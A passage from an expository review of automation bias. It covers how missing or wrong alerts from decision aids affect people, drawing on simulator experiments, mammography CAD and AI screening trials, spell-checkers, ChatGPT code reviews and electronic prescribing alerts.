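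Careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable, and the comparison was not planned in advance, so this finding does not show that making pilots feel accountable would make them more careful. The experiment does cast doubt on the hope that users will check cases the aid did not flag because they have been told they remain responsible for the decision. Hospitals and software companies commonly give clinicians that message.

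### Advice that vanishes and advice that is wrong

Skitka's students followed 65% of wrong recommendations and missed 41% of unannounced events, but they encountered both kinds of failure repeatedly and intermixed. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, isolated the effect of an aid's first failure. Participants ran a simulated process-control system and diagnosed its faults with help from an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A control group never had an aid.

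Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than missing advice did, but participants whose advice had vanished also took longer to reach a diagnosis. A similar experiment, *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, also found that diagnosis was significantly worse the first time an aid failed during a fault.

The participants in Wickens's experiment had a fault to diagnose and were used to receiving advice about it, so they could tell when the advice was missing. They still had to produce a diagnosis, and they could use their own skills to do so, though this took some time. A student whose aid fails to announce a gauge event has not been asked a question and sees nothing on the screen to show that a prompt is missing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that missed prompts are the lesser danger for these students.

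Advice that disappears is therefore more like a reminder service that has visibly stopped than like a missed alert. Wickens and colleagues also distinguish aids that advise on decisions from systems that alert, though they add that false alarms have caused more trouble than misses in alerting systems too.

The total harm from each type of failure also depends on how often it happens. At Skitka's error rates, an aid would cause more omission errors than commission errors if it missed events more than 1.6 times as often as it gave wrong recommendations. Raising the threshold for a message to reduce false alarms increases missed events relative to wrong recommendations.

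### After people have experienced a miss

Experiencing the aid's failures might make people check silent cases, even if warnings don't. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), with 24 engineering students and an earlier version of the life-support simulation. The aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and caught all ten for the rest.

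In the test that followed, the aid caught nine faults in a row and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% (about eight of ten) failed to detect that fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% (about two of eleven) of those who had experienced misses. The groups were tiny, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

Unlike Skitka's, this simulation also measured how often people looked, because readings stayed hidden until the student clicked on them. While the aid was silent and nothing was wrong, students who had experienced misses opened about 19 readings a minute, and the others about 14. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that people check less during silence when they have never seen the aid miss anything. Students who caught the first miss had not checked noticeably more than students who didn't,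 but with so few people, only a very strong relationship would have been visible.

When the aid missed another fault a little later, the difference between the groups had disappeared, and 22% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to detect the fault, compared with 18% of the others. Experiencing one real miss had improved the warned students' detection, which the warning alone had not done.

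However, experiencing misses had no effect on how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students accepted it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that found the reverse: students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully, but did not look around more while the aid was silent. Together, the two results match Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance. For hospitals, they suggest that daily experience of pointless alerts does not teach clinicians to be suspicious when no alert appears.

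It is less clear how long such a lesson lasts. Manzey and colleagues exposed some students to one wrong diagnosis at the start of a session. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed high even then. They made 97.4% of the essential checks, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure. When another wrong diagnosis came, 4.5% of them accepted it, compared with 20.4% of the other students. But the longest of these sessions lasted about two hours, and in real work such habits develop over months and years. The failure was also a wrong diagnosis, so nobody knows whether the effect of a miss would last as long.

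All of these lessons depended on people finding out that the aid had failed. In Bahner's training sessions, students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter checked their notes against a list of the actual faults and told them what they had missed. In the test, an undetected fault drove the system into a state that was hard to ignore. In Skitka's experiment, the gauges returned to normal without any signal, so a student could miss all six events and never find out. A hospital that wanted to teach clinicians by experience would have to know which of its alerts had failed to appear, or stage failures deliberately.

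## Software that marks suspicious places: mammograms, prose and program code

Most participants in the simulator experiments were students, and a gauge they overlooked went back to normal within ten seconds. Breast screening gives people a better chance of noticing a problem unaided. The readers of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) are specialists who do this work routinely, and a cancer visible on the film stays there however long they look. For each woman, the reader examines two views of each breast and decides whether to recall her for further tests.

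Computer-aided detection (CAD) is meant to guard against oversights in reading mammograms. The older software analysed the images and marked places that might contain a sign of cancer, leaving the reader to judge whether they did. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied R2 ImageChecker, which printed its marks on paper. Readers were told to study the films as usual before looking at the marks. In an earlier evaluation, the program had marked around 90% of cancers, but it also placed an average of about two marks per case, so most of its marks in ordinary screening must have been false.

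A British trial had already tested this program with 50 readers and 180 cases, 60 of them cancers. Each reader saw every case twice, once with the marks and once without. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers recalled or how many normal cases they passed.

Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the trial and found that readers made a different recall decision on about 28% of the paired viewings, which this average had hidden. Some of these changes are ordinary inconsistency, since experts often change their minds about the same image. But readers who had been unsure about a normal case without the software tended to move towards "no recall" with it, and there was no matching improvement for cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers were taking the absence of marks as reassurance, which the designers had not intended.

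Reassurance does no harm if the case is normal. The trial contained only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show what happens when the reassurance is false.

### Cancers without a mark

Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked ten of the cancers correctly. On another 11 it had placed marks only in the wrong area, and it had left nine with no marks at all. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the set with the printouts. They recalled so few of the cancers that Alberdi and colleagues ran a second study, in which 19 other readers saw the same films without the software. The table gives the share of readings that ended in a recall:

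| Type of case | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong area (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, some marks (12) | 8% | 13% |
| Normal, no marks (18) | 6% | 12% |

Readers with the software recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Taken at face value, the difference of 25 percentage points is harm caused by the software.

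The two groups could not have been randomly assigned, however, because the second study was a reaction to the first. Qualifications don't obviously explain the gap. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, the most highly qualified readers, compared with six of the 19 without it, yet the group with the software did worse. But that group also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where a missing mark can't be to blame, although the nine-point difference was not statistically significant. If it reflects a general reluctance to recall among readers with the software, the missing marks could explain only about 16 of the 25 points.

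Some of the cancers may also have been impossible to see. Six senior readers re-examined them, knowing where each one was, and Alberdi and colleagues used their answers to class six cancers as probably undetectable by mammography. With those six excluded, readers still recalled fewer of the unmarked cancers with the software (33%) than without it (54%). Excluding them may be too cautious. Four of the six were unmarked, and the published percentages imply that readers without the software recalled about 36% of those four, three times their rate for unmarked normal cases, so there was probably something to see. Readers with the software recalled only about 6% of the four, no more than they recalled of the unmarked normal cases.

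The test set was also unlike ordinary screening. Half of its cases were cancers, whereas *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* gives a typical figure of under 1%. Both groups saw the same cases, so the high proportion of cancers can't easily explain the difference between the groups, but it makes the size of the effect a poor guide to what happens in clinics.

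The other oddity is that the software missed two in three cancers in the new set, compared with roughly three in ten in the earlier trial, and nobody told the readers. Each of the trial's sets of 60 had contained only one or two unmarked cancers, among 6 to 11 unmarked normal cases, so the chance of cancer when a printout had no marks was between one in twelve and one in four. In the new set it was one in three. This makes the experiment more useful here, because the readers were in much the same position as clinicians whose software has deteriorated without any outward sign.

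The readers were experienced and had used the software before, but some do not seem to have noticed that it was missing more cancers, and some took its failure to mark them for an improvement. Ten of the 20 filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the marks more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

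### Why "complacency" is too simple

In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues argue that these errors don't occur only because readers trust the software and stop looking carefully, partly because the marks could influence readers who said they distrusted it. Besides a shortened search, they point to readers who take a missing mark as evidence that a doubtful feature is harmless, and to readers who demand stronger signs before recalling anyone without a prompt.

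False marks can shorten the search even when the reader doesn't believe them. Radiologists like to work out why each mark is there, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. Readers can also dismiss a correct mark when obviously false ones surround it, so they can do worse with the software even on cancers that it marked.

A missing mark has more influence when readers are uncertain. If a case is hard to judge and they have no better information, they may rely on software that they would otherwise disregard. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of this with cancers that were difficult to detect. This is a problem because the software is also likely to miss faint cancers.

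The recall figures for unmarked cases allow a rough check on these explanations. Readers recalled 6% of the unmarked normal cases with the software and 12% without it. Under the bell-curve model that Meyer and Kuchar use, a threshold strict enough to cause this drop would also have cut recalls of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 32%. The actual figure was 21%, so readers may also have searched less thoroughly. Without the six doubtful cancers, the model predicts 39%, and readers recalled 33%. By this estimate, the stricter threshold accounts for most of the loss. But the calculation compares averages from different readers on a handful of cases, so it can't settle how much each explanation contributed.

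The choice of remedy depends on the explanation. A hospital might require readers to record a provisional decision before they see any marks, as the ISABEL researchers did with diagnoses. This should discourage readers from skipping the search, but it adds a step to a busy reader's work, and time pressure shortens searches. It also does little about a reader whose threshold has already risen after months of using the software.

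A further analysis of the British trial, which AuntMinnieEurope reports from an interview with Alberdi, found both benefits and harms, depending on how good the reader was at detecting cancers and how difficult the case was. An average over readers and cases can hide both. A program may therefore help most patients while increasing the risk for a few, such as women whose cancers are hard to see. Alberdi and colleagues point out that an aid can also transfer risk between age or ethnic groups.

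### Where readers look

Alberdi's experiments recorded decisions but not eye movements. In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eye movements of 47 untrained observers during a visual search task. The observers searched the images less completely when CAD marks were present. According to Ridley, in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, they spent much more time on the marked areas and less on the rest. Their gains on marked targets roughly equalled their losses on unmarked ones.

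This fits the British trial, in which the software changed many decisions without changing the average. It is also direct evidence of a shortened search, whereas the recall figures were only indirect evidence. But untrained observers have no established way of searching an image, so marks may steer them more easily than radiologists.

A more recent experiment tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms with and without a current AI system. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that with the AI, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent longer on regions that contained real lesions, while their average reading time hardly changed. Their gaze also covered a smaller area of the breast, so the AI narrowed the search as the old marks had done.

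A narrower search is a good use of time if the AI marks the right places. But it makes readers more likely to miss cancers elsewhere in the image, and the better the AI, the fewer such cancers an experiment will contain. To see this effect, Alberdi and colleagues had to deliberately collect cases where the software had failed, and the effect is unlikely to show up in an average over 150 examinations.

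### An AI that questions a normal reading

The older program put marks on most cases. Newer systems are far more selective, and some of them respond to the radiologist's own decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of this kind, PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in the German screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

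The AI system, made by the German company Vara, tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone had read them. It also rated a small number as highly suspicious, but did not flag these at first. The radiologist read the images without help, and the system displayed an alert only if the radiologist judged them normal. The alert marked the suspicious region and included a request to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net. It is a prompt in the sense used here because it appears after a decision and gives the radiologist a chance to change it.

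At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of the women. Among them, the safety net had this effect:

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alert shown after a normal reading | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a very good yield for a warning system. These 204 cancers made up 12% of the 1,679 found in the AI group.

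Eisemann and colleagues write that the safety net's 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably too strong, because each woman had two readers, and the second might have flagged a cancer that the first had not. Still, the 204 cancers come to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the overall difference the study estimated. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI.

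The result depends heavily on that adjustment. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left the AI group with fewer likely cancers to find. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and give most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI. The result held up in the many checks they ran, but several of them worked for Vara, and a randomised trial would have avoided the imbalance between the groups.

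Less is known about the cancers for which no alert appeared. Radiologists using the AI found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that it had tagged "normal". They sent 8,032 of these examinations to a consensus conference despite the tag, so they were evidently still willing to overrule it. The 20 exclude any cancers missed by both the AI and the two readers, which would come to light later, through symptoms or at the next screening.

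In the control group, the AI also rated the examinations, but nobody saw the results. Radiologists there found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations with a hidden "normal" rating, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 where the tag was visible. The difference is weak evidence that the tag made readers less careful, because very few cancers were found, the radiologists chose which examinations went into which group, and they sent almost the same share to a consensus conference in both, 5.2% with the tag and 5.1% without. They did read tagged examinations quickly, in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those on which the AI gave no verdict.

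These unclassified examinations, about 39% of the AI group, are a form of abstention. The software gave no alert for any cancer among them, whatever the radiologist decided. No one yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists saw and rejected were for cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

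An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. Some interval cancers were invisible or absent at screening, and others were missed. Counting them is the closest thing to a direct check on cases the software didn't mark, because the count doesn't depend on a reader or a program having noticed anything.

The best figures come from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI used a risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read an examination, and it also marked suspicious findings. This cut the reading workload by 44%. The danger was that an examination showing a cancer would get a low score and go to one radiologist instead of two, with no mark to help.

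Two years later, there had been 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval is 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a fall of about a third or a rise of almost a fifth. The trial established that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the count but claims more than the trial established.

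Sensitivity, here the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. The difference comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening, which raises sensitivity even if some of those cancers would never have caused any trouble. Such harmless cancers are a less likely explanation because the increase appeared for invasive cancers and not for early, in-situ ones.

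MASAI compares two whole screening systems, one with AI and one without, which is the comparison that matters most to a health service. If radiologists relied too much on the absence of an AI mark in some cases, the AI's benefits elsewhere were large enough to outweigh the harm. The trial does not measure how many of the 82 interval cancers a radiologist would have caught without the AI.

The British evaluation *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It detected 25.0% of interval cancers, which by definition had got past the human readers. The AI therefore does worse on the cancers that people miss than on cancers in general, so its errors and theirs are not independent. As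 Meyer and Kuchar warned, this makes agreement between a reader and a silent program less reassuring than it looks.

The same system then ran at 12 sites without influencing any decisions. The images there differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate its threshold. If a hospital had installed such a system without checking it, the system could have flagged too little or too much from the first day.

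### Spelling mistakes that nobody underlined

Spell-checkers are the most familiar software of this kind. In an experiment published in 2005, Dennis Galletta and his colleagues asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five mistakes that the checker underlined, five correct passages that it wrongly underlined, and five mistakes that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their scores on standardised verbal tests.

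With the checker off, the stronger writers found far more of the five unflagged mistakes than the weaker ones did. With it on, the stronger writers left about twice as many uncorrected and did no better than the weaker writers. The checker harmed the weaker writers' performance less because they would have missed many of those mistakes anyway.

The checker helped with the mistakes it underlined, especially for weaker writers. But both stronger and weaker writers followed its advice and introduced errors into correct passages. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported totals for 33 undergraduates: stronger writers had 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while weaker writers had 12.3 and 17. These totals combine all three kinds of error, and the letter was written to contain twice as many of the checker's failures as its successes, so they do not show that spell-checkers make ordinary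 letters worse.

The students had less excuse for relying on the software than the mammogram readers did. An earlier test had found that Word's checker caught only six of the 20 most common grammatical errors, so the absence of a grammar warning was weak evidence that a sentence was correct. The absence of a spelling warning was presumably much stronger evidence, since software can easily catch a misspelling that is not a word. Perhaps the students trusted the checker on "role-out" because it had been reliable on simpler errors.

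### Code reviewers and the flagged lines

Before a team accepts a change to a program, another developer usually reads it and comments on any problems. Software can now write such comments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how these automated comments affect human reviewers. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, from misleading documentation to faulty logic, and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers.

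Developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), which they could change or add to. For the last third, the researchers wrote a review that pointed out every planted problem, then told the developers that a machine had written it.

The ChatGPT reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from them ended up with a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. If they had found the other problems at the same rate as the unaided developers, they would have reached about 70%. That estimate is rough, partly because the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find, but the results suggest that the developers found only about one in seven of them.

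Reviewers who started with ChatGPT's comments still looked for issues themselves. Their final reviews contained an average of 11.8 issues, 7.1 kept from ChatGPT and nearly five of their own, but they mostly stayed near lines that already had comments. Individual reviews covered about as many lines of code in each group. Together, however, the reviews that started with ChatGPT's comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews, because unaided reviewers looked in more varied places. A team that relies on two reviewers to catch each other's oversights loses some of that protection if both start from the same list, much as Skitka's crews did with a shared aid.

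Most of what ChatGPT contributed was minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3, and the planted ones averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the additional ones ChatGPT raised. One bug it missed made a function convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. The developers who reviewed the code did not report more confidence in their reviews, though working through a list of small improvements might well make a reviewer feel that the code had been thoroughly examined.

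With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment can't rule out a moderate gain or loss in the number of planted problems found. GPT-4 is also well behind current models, which would probably miss fewer of these problems. Better comments would raise the number of problems found, but they would also give reviewers better reason to skip lines without comments. When the supplied review listed every planted problem, developers readily accepted it and usually kept the whole list.

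*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, examined a different sort of marking. Participants reviewed four short Python files in which some segments were labelled as written by a fictional AI tool. They gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but spent more time on it. Because the labels marked the code's origin rather than possible faults, the experiment has little bearing on whether people neglect lines that an AI reviewer has passed without comment.

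Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the machine's review only after the developer has submitted their own comments. PRAIM's safety net works in a similar order, as did the ISABEL studies. In all three cases, people may search less carefully when they know that suggestions are coming. The change would also make reviews take longer. Even developers who had a complete list of the planted problems from the start took as long as those who worked alone, because they had to check each comment against the code.

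## Electronic prescribing: dangerous orders with no alert

In electronic prescribing, the prescriber selects a drug, dose and route, and the software checks the order against the patient's record, including laboratory results and other prescriptions. If it finds a conflict, it displays an alert, and the prescriber can withdraw the order or confirm it anyway. The *Factsheet* (2026) from the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that grades hospitals on safety, gives drug interactions, allergies and overdoses as typical reasons for an alert. The alert is the prescriber's last prompt to reconsider, though a pharmacist may still catch the mistake.

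An alert can appear only if someone has written a rule for the problem, the record contains the relevant fact, and the hospital has left the alert switched on. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that most US hospitals buy their rules from an outside company and choose which alerts to show. Some checks, such as whether the dose is too high, need only the prescription. *The impact of patient information on prescribing errors* explains that others depend on facts about the patient, such as kidney function or pregnancy. Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in the record, so a sound rule about harm to a fetus often lacks the data it needs to trigger an alert.

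Other errors fall outside the rules. An order entered for the wrong patient may be safe for the person whose record is open. If a doctor forgets a drug that the patient needs, there is no order to check. But ordering by computer prevents some errors without an alert. In *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, unclear, incomplete and procedurally faulty orders fell by more than 90% on the wards that switched to electronic prescribing. Much of that benefit presumably comes from the order form and would remain if the alerts failed.

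### An experiment with working, failed and absent alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested what happens when the alert is missing. They recruited 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees, who would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. Each student worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students were told to leave out any medicine they believed to be an error.

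In three of the cases there was no software support. The researchers told the students this and advised them to use the built-in drug reference. In three others the software worked and showed an alert when the student entered the dangerous order. In the remaining three it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. The students knew only that the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check with the reference. The researchers assigned cases to conditions at random for each student.

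Each condition included a simple case with three medicines, another simple case with an interruption, and a complex case with eight medicines and a longer history. The interruption was a dose calculation that students had to finish before they could continue. The table gives the share of dangerous orders that students failed to detect:

| Type of case | No software | Working alerts | Failed alerts |
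|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| All | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |

Students missed dangerous orders 69.5 percentage points more often when alerts failed than when they worked. Of this difference, 40.8 points were lost benefit, the increase in missed orders when students had no software instead of working alerts. The other 28.7 points were induced harm, errors that the same students, on average, caught when they knew nothing was checking their orders.

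Neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed how many errors students missed. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the complex cases were not much harder than the simple ones, since students without software missed about half the errors in both. Interrupted students could also see their partly completed orders on screen, which would have helped them resume.

### Relative changes and percentage points

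Students made 320 prescribing errors with no software, 132 with working alerts and 597 when alerts failed. Working alerts therefore cut the number of errors by 58.8%, and failed alerts raised it by 86.6%. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* mistakes these relative changes for error rates. Lyell and colleagues write that students missed "28.7% more" errors when alerts failed than with no software, but the difference is 28.7 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 58%.

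The 86.6% increase is a poor measure of what a missing alert does, because it covers every kind of prescribing error. Compared with students who had no software, those with failed alerts refused 205 more safe medicines and missed 118 more dangerous ones, but made 46 fewer other mistakes, such as copying a dose wrongly. False alerts therefore contributed more to the increase than missing ones did. The totals also come from unequal numbers of cases. Students were interrupted only while viewing drug information, and the researchers dropped cases with no interruption, which removed more cases without software than with failed alerts. Per case, the increase was probably between 70% and 80%.

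Even the 28.7 points may not be due to the missing alert alone. Whenever the software missed the dangerous order, it also flagged a safe one. Students who had come to expect one alert per case might have assumed the software had found the problem and stopped looking. In a hospital, a prescriber who gets no alert for a dangerous order often gets no false alert either. To separate the two effects, the experiment would have needed a condition in which the software missed the dangerous order and flagged nothing else. Alberdi's mammogram readers who used the software fell furthest behind those without it on cancers with no marks at all, which is a hint that a missing alert can do harm by itself.

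The students also worked from a drug list supplied with the case rather than choosing the drugs themselves, much as a junior doctor re-enters a patient's existing medicines on admission. The experiment therefore measures whether people notice a danger, but provides little evidence about whether they would defend a choice of their own.

### Whether students stopped checking

The drug reference contained enough information to identify every error, and the system logged each time a student opened it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used these logs to find out whether students checked less when they had software. They excluded interrupted cases and found that students opened the reference at least once in 64.7% of the rest. Eleven students never opened it, and 34 used it in every case.

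Significantly fewer students looked up the dangerous drug when its alert failed than when there was no software. When the alert worked, they looked it up about as often as without software, perhaps because the alert named the drug and gave direct access to its page.

Students also spent less of their time reading the reference when they had the software. In cases where they used the reference, it took up an estimated 34% of their time with no software, 18.2% with working alerts and 26.6% with failed ones. The last figure probably overstates how much they checked for dangers the software had missed, because some of that reading would have been about the safe drug that the false alert named.

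Among students who looked up the dangerous drug, 35% still missed the error with no software, and 46% missed it when the alert had failed. This resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" that Manzey and colleagues found in their spacecraft simulation. If the software had only made students less likely to look up the drug, the two percentages should have been about the same. The gap suggests that some students also read less carefully with the software, though it may partly reflect which students chose to look.

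Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that students missed errors because they checked less. The random assignment supports the claim that the software changed how much students checked. The evidence that less checking caused the missed errors is weaker, because students chose what to look up. A student who already suspected a drug had more reason to open its page, and was more likely to catch the error anyway.

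An earlier analysis of the same experiment, summarised in the 2019 paper, examined whether students relied on the software because they were overloaded. Students who missed dangerous orders had a lower cognitive load than those who caught them. This fits the idea that those who missed the orders were putting in less effort. It could also mean that spotting an error creates work, since the student then has to decide what to do about it.

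Overload is an unlikely explanation, because the students had no time limit and no other patients. Unlike the participants in the flight simulators, they had only one task, apart from occasional interruptions, and they still missed far more errors when the alerts failed.

The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. Only seven of the 120 students had any training in electronic prescribing, and more than half rated their knowledge of medicines as fair. Experienced doctors would presumably recognise more of the dangerous orders without an alert. The students also knew that no patient could be harmed.

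The software failed in half of the supported cases, which is a lot for a system described as highly accurate. Students who noticed might have become more suspicious, as Bahner's did after experiencing misses, which would have reduced the measured harm. Prescribers in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* also saw a risk of relying too much on such systems, but interviews can't show how often this happens. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera called for replications with more experienced clinicians.

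### How often hospital software misses dangerous orders

The Leapfrog Group's simulated-order test measures how often systems in use at hospitals fail to give an alert. A hospital registers fictitious patients in its own system, with ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results. A clinician who routinely prescribes there then enters a list of dangerous orders and records any advice that appears. Messages that go only to a pharmacist do not count, according to the Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025). The test also includes harmless orders, to catch hospitals that report alerts where there should be none.

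Almost all of the dangerous orders come from real incidents that injured or killed patients. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports that hospitals' average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so about a third of the orders still produced no warning that year. Co and colleagues put recent scores at about 75%.

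Co and colleagues also tested a widely used set of drug rules, Medi-Span, with every alert switched on and before any hospital had altered it. They compared the result with the average for hospitals that used Medi-Span in 2018. The table shows the share of dangerous orders that set off a warning:

| Problem with the order | Medi-Span as supplied | Hospital average |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
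| Wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 100% | 80.4% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| All orders | 94% | 65.7% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81.2% |

Gaps in the rules therefore don't explain most of these missed prompts. Hospitals can set how severe an interaction must be, or how far a dose must exceed the recommended maximum, before an alert appears. They have reason to raise these thresholds, because displaying every possible alert would overwhelm prescribers. Some hospitals scored zero in a whole category, which suggests they had switched those alerts off or the alerts had stopped working.

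The route category shows that a hospital can also improve on the rules it bought. Some hospitals remove dangerous options from the order form, which makes an alert unnecessary. For example, their prescribers can order the cancer drug vincristine only for injection into a vein, not into the spinal fluid.

Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which has an interest in showing that hospitals are at fault. But scores also vary widely among hospitals with the same software. In preliminary results from the 2024 test, 16 hospitals in one group scored between 26% and 89%, although they all used the same record system and drug rules.

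Coverage is no better for the categories missing from the table. In *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance*, Classen, Longhurst and colleagues (2023) reported that a sample of 112 hospitals scored an average of 52.4% on orders that conflicted with laboratory results and 32.6% on orders where the patient needed monitoring.

Published pass rates give a more favorable impression. WUSF's *Florida hospitals surge to seventh nationally in Leapfrog's spring safety grades* (2026) reports that 90% of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard in 2025. The standard requires a hospital to enter at least 85% of its inpatient medication orders by computer and score at least 60% on the test, so a hospital that meets it may still get no warning for four in ten of the dangerous orders.

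Actual performance could be worse than the scores. Hospitals volunteer for the survey that includes the test, and those most concerned about safety may be more likely to take part. The test patients also have complete records, whereas a real patient's record may not include kidney results or mention a pregnancy.

Higher scores seem to go with less harm. Co and colleagues cite a study that found a 43% lower rate of preventable drug injuries for every five-point increase in the score. That relationship can't hold over the whole range, since a 15-point increase would then eliminate about four fifths of these injuries. Hospitals with better software probably also differ in other ways.

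### Combining the two sets of results

The test measures how often the software misses a dangerous order, and Lyell's experiment measures what people do when that happens. Together they allow a rough estimate of how many dangerous orders go ahead. If prescribers behaved like Lyell's students and the software warned about 75 of every 100 dangerous orders, they would let through about 6 of the 75 with an alert and 19 of the 25 without one, a total of about 26. With no software they would let through 49. The software would therefore prevent almost half of the dangerous orders that would otherwise go ahead, and most of those that remained would be ones without an alert. Of those 19, about 12 would have gone through anyway, and prescribers would have stopped the other 7 if they had not had the software.

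At these rates, software has to flag 41% of dangerous orders before it reduces the number that go through. The hospital that scored 26% in 2024 was well below that level, as were the 2018 average scores for drugs that are unsafe for the patient's age or diagnosis. At a detection rate of 22%, prescribers who relied on the software as the students did would let through about 63 of every 100 dangerous orders, compared with 49 if they had no software. Hospitals have improved since 2018, and by 2019 the average for age, diagnosis and daily dose together was 56.6% among the Medi-Span hospitals.

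The calculation assumes that people rely on the software equally for every kind of error. Lyell's students had little choice but to do so, because the researchers did not tell them which errors the software checked for. A doctor who knew that the software rarely warned about age-related errors could look for them without its help and avoid much of the harm. But allergy alerts almost always work, and a doctor who sees them regularly may assume the software is just as reliable for age-related errors.

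## Hospital alerts that stopped firing without notice

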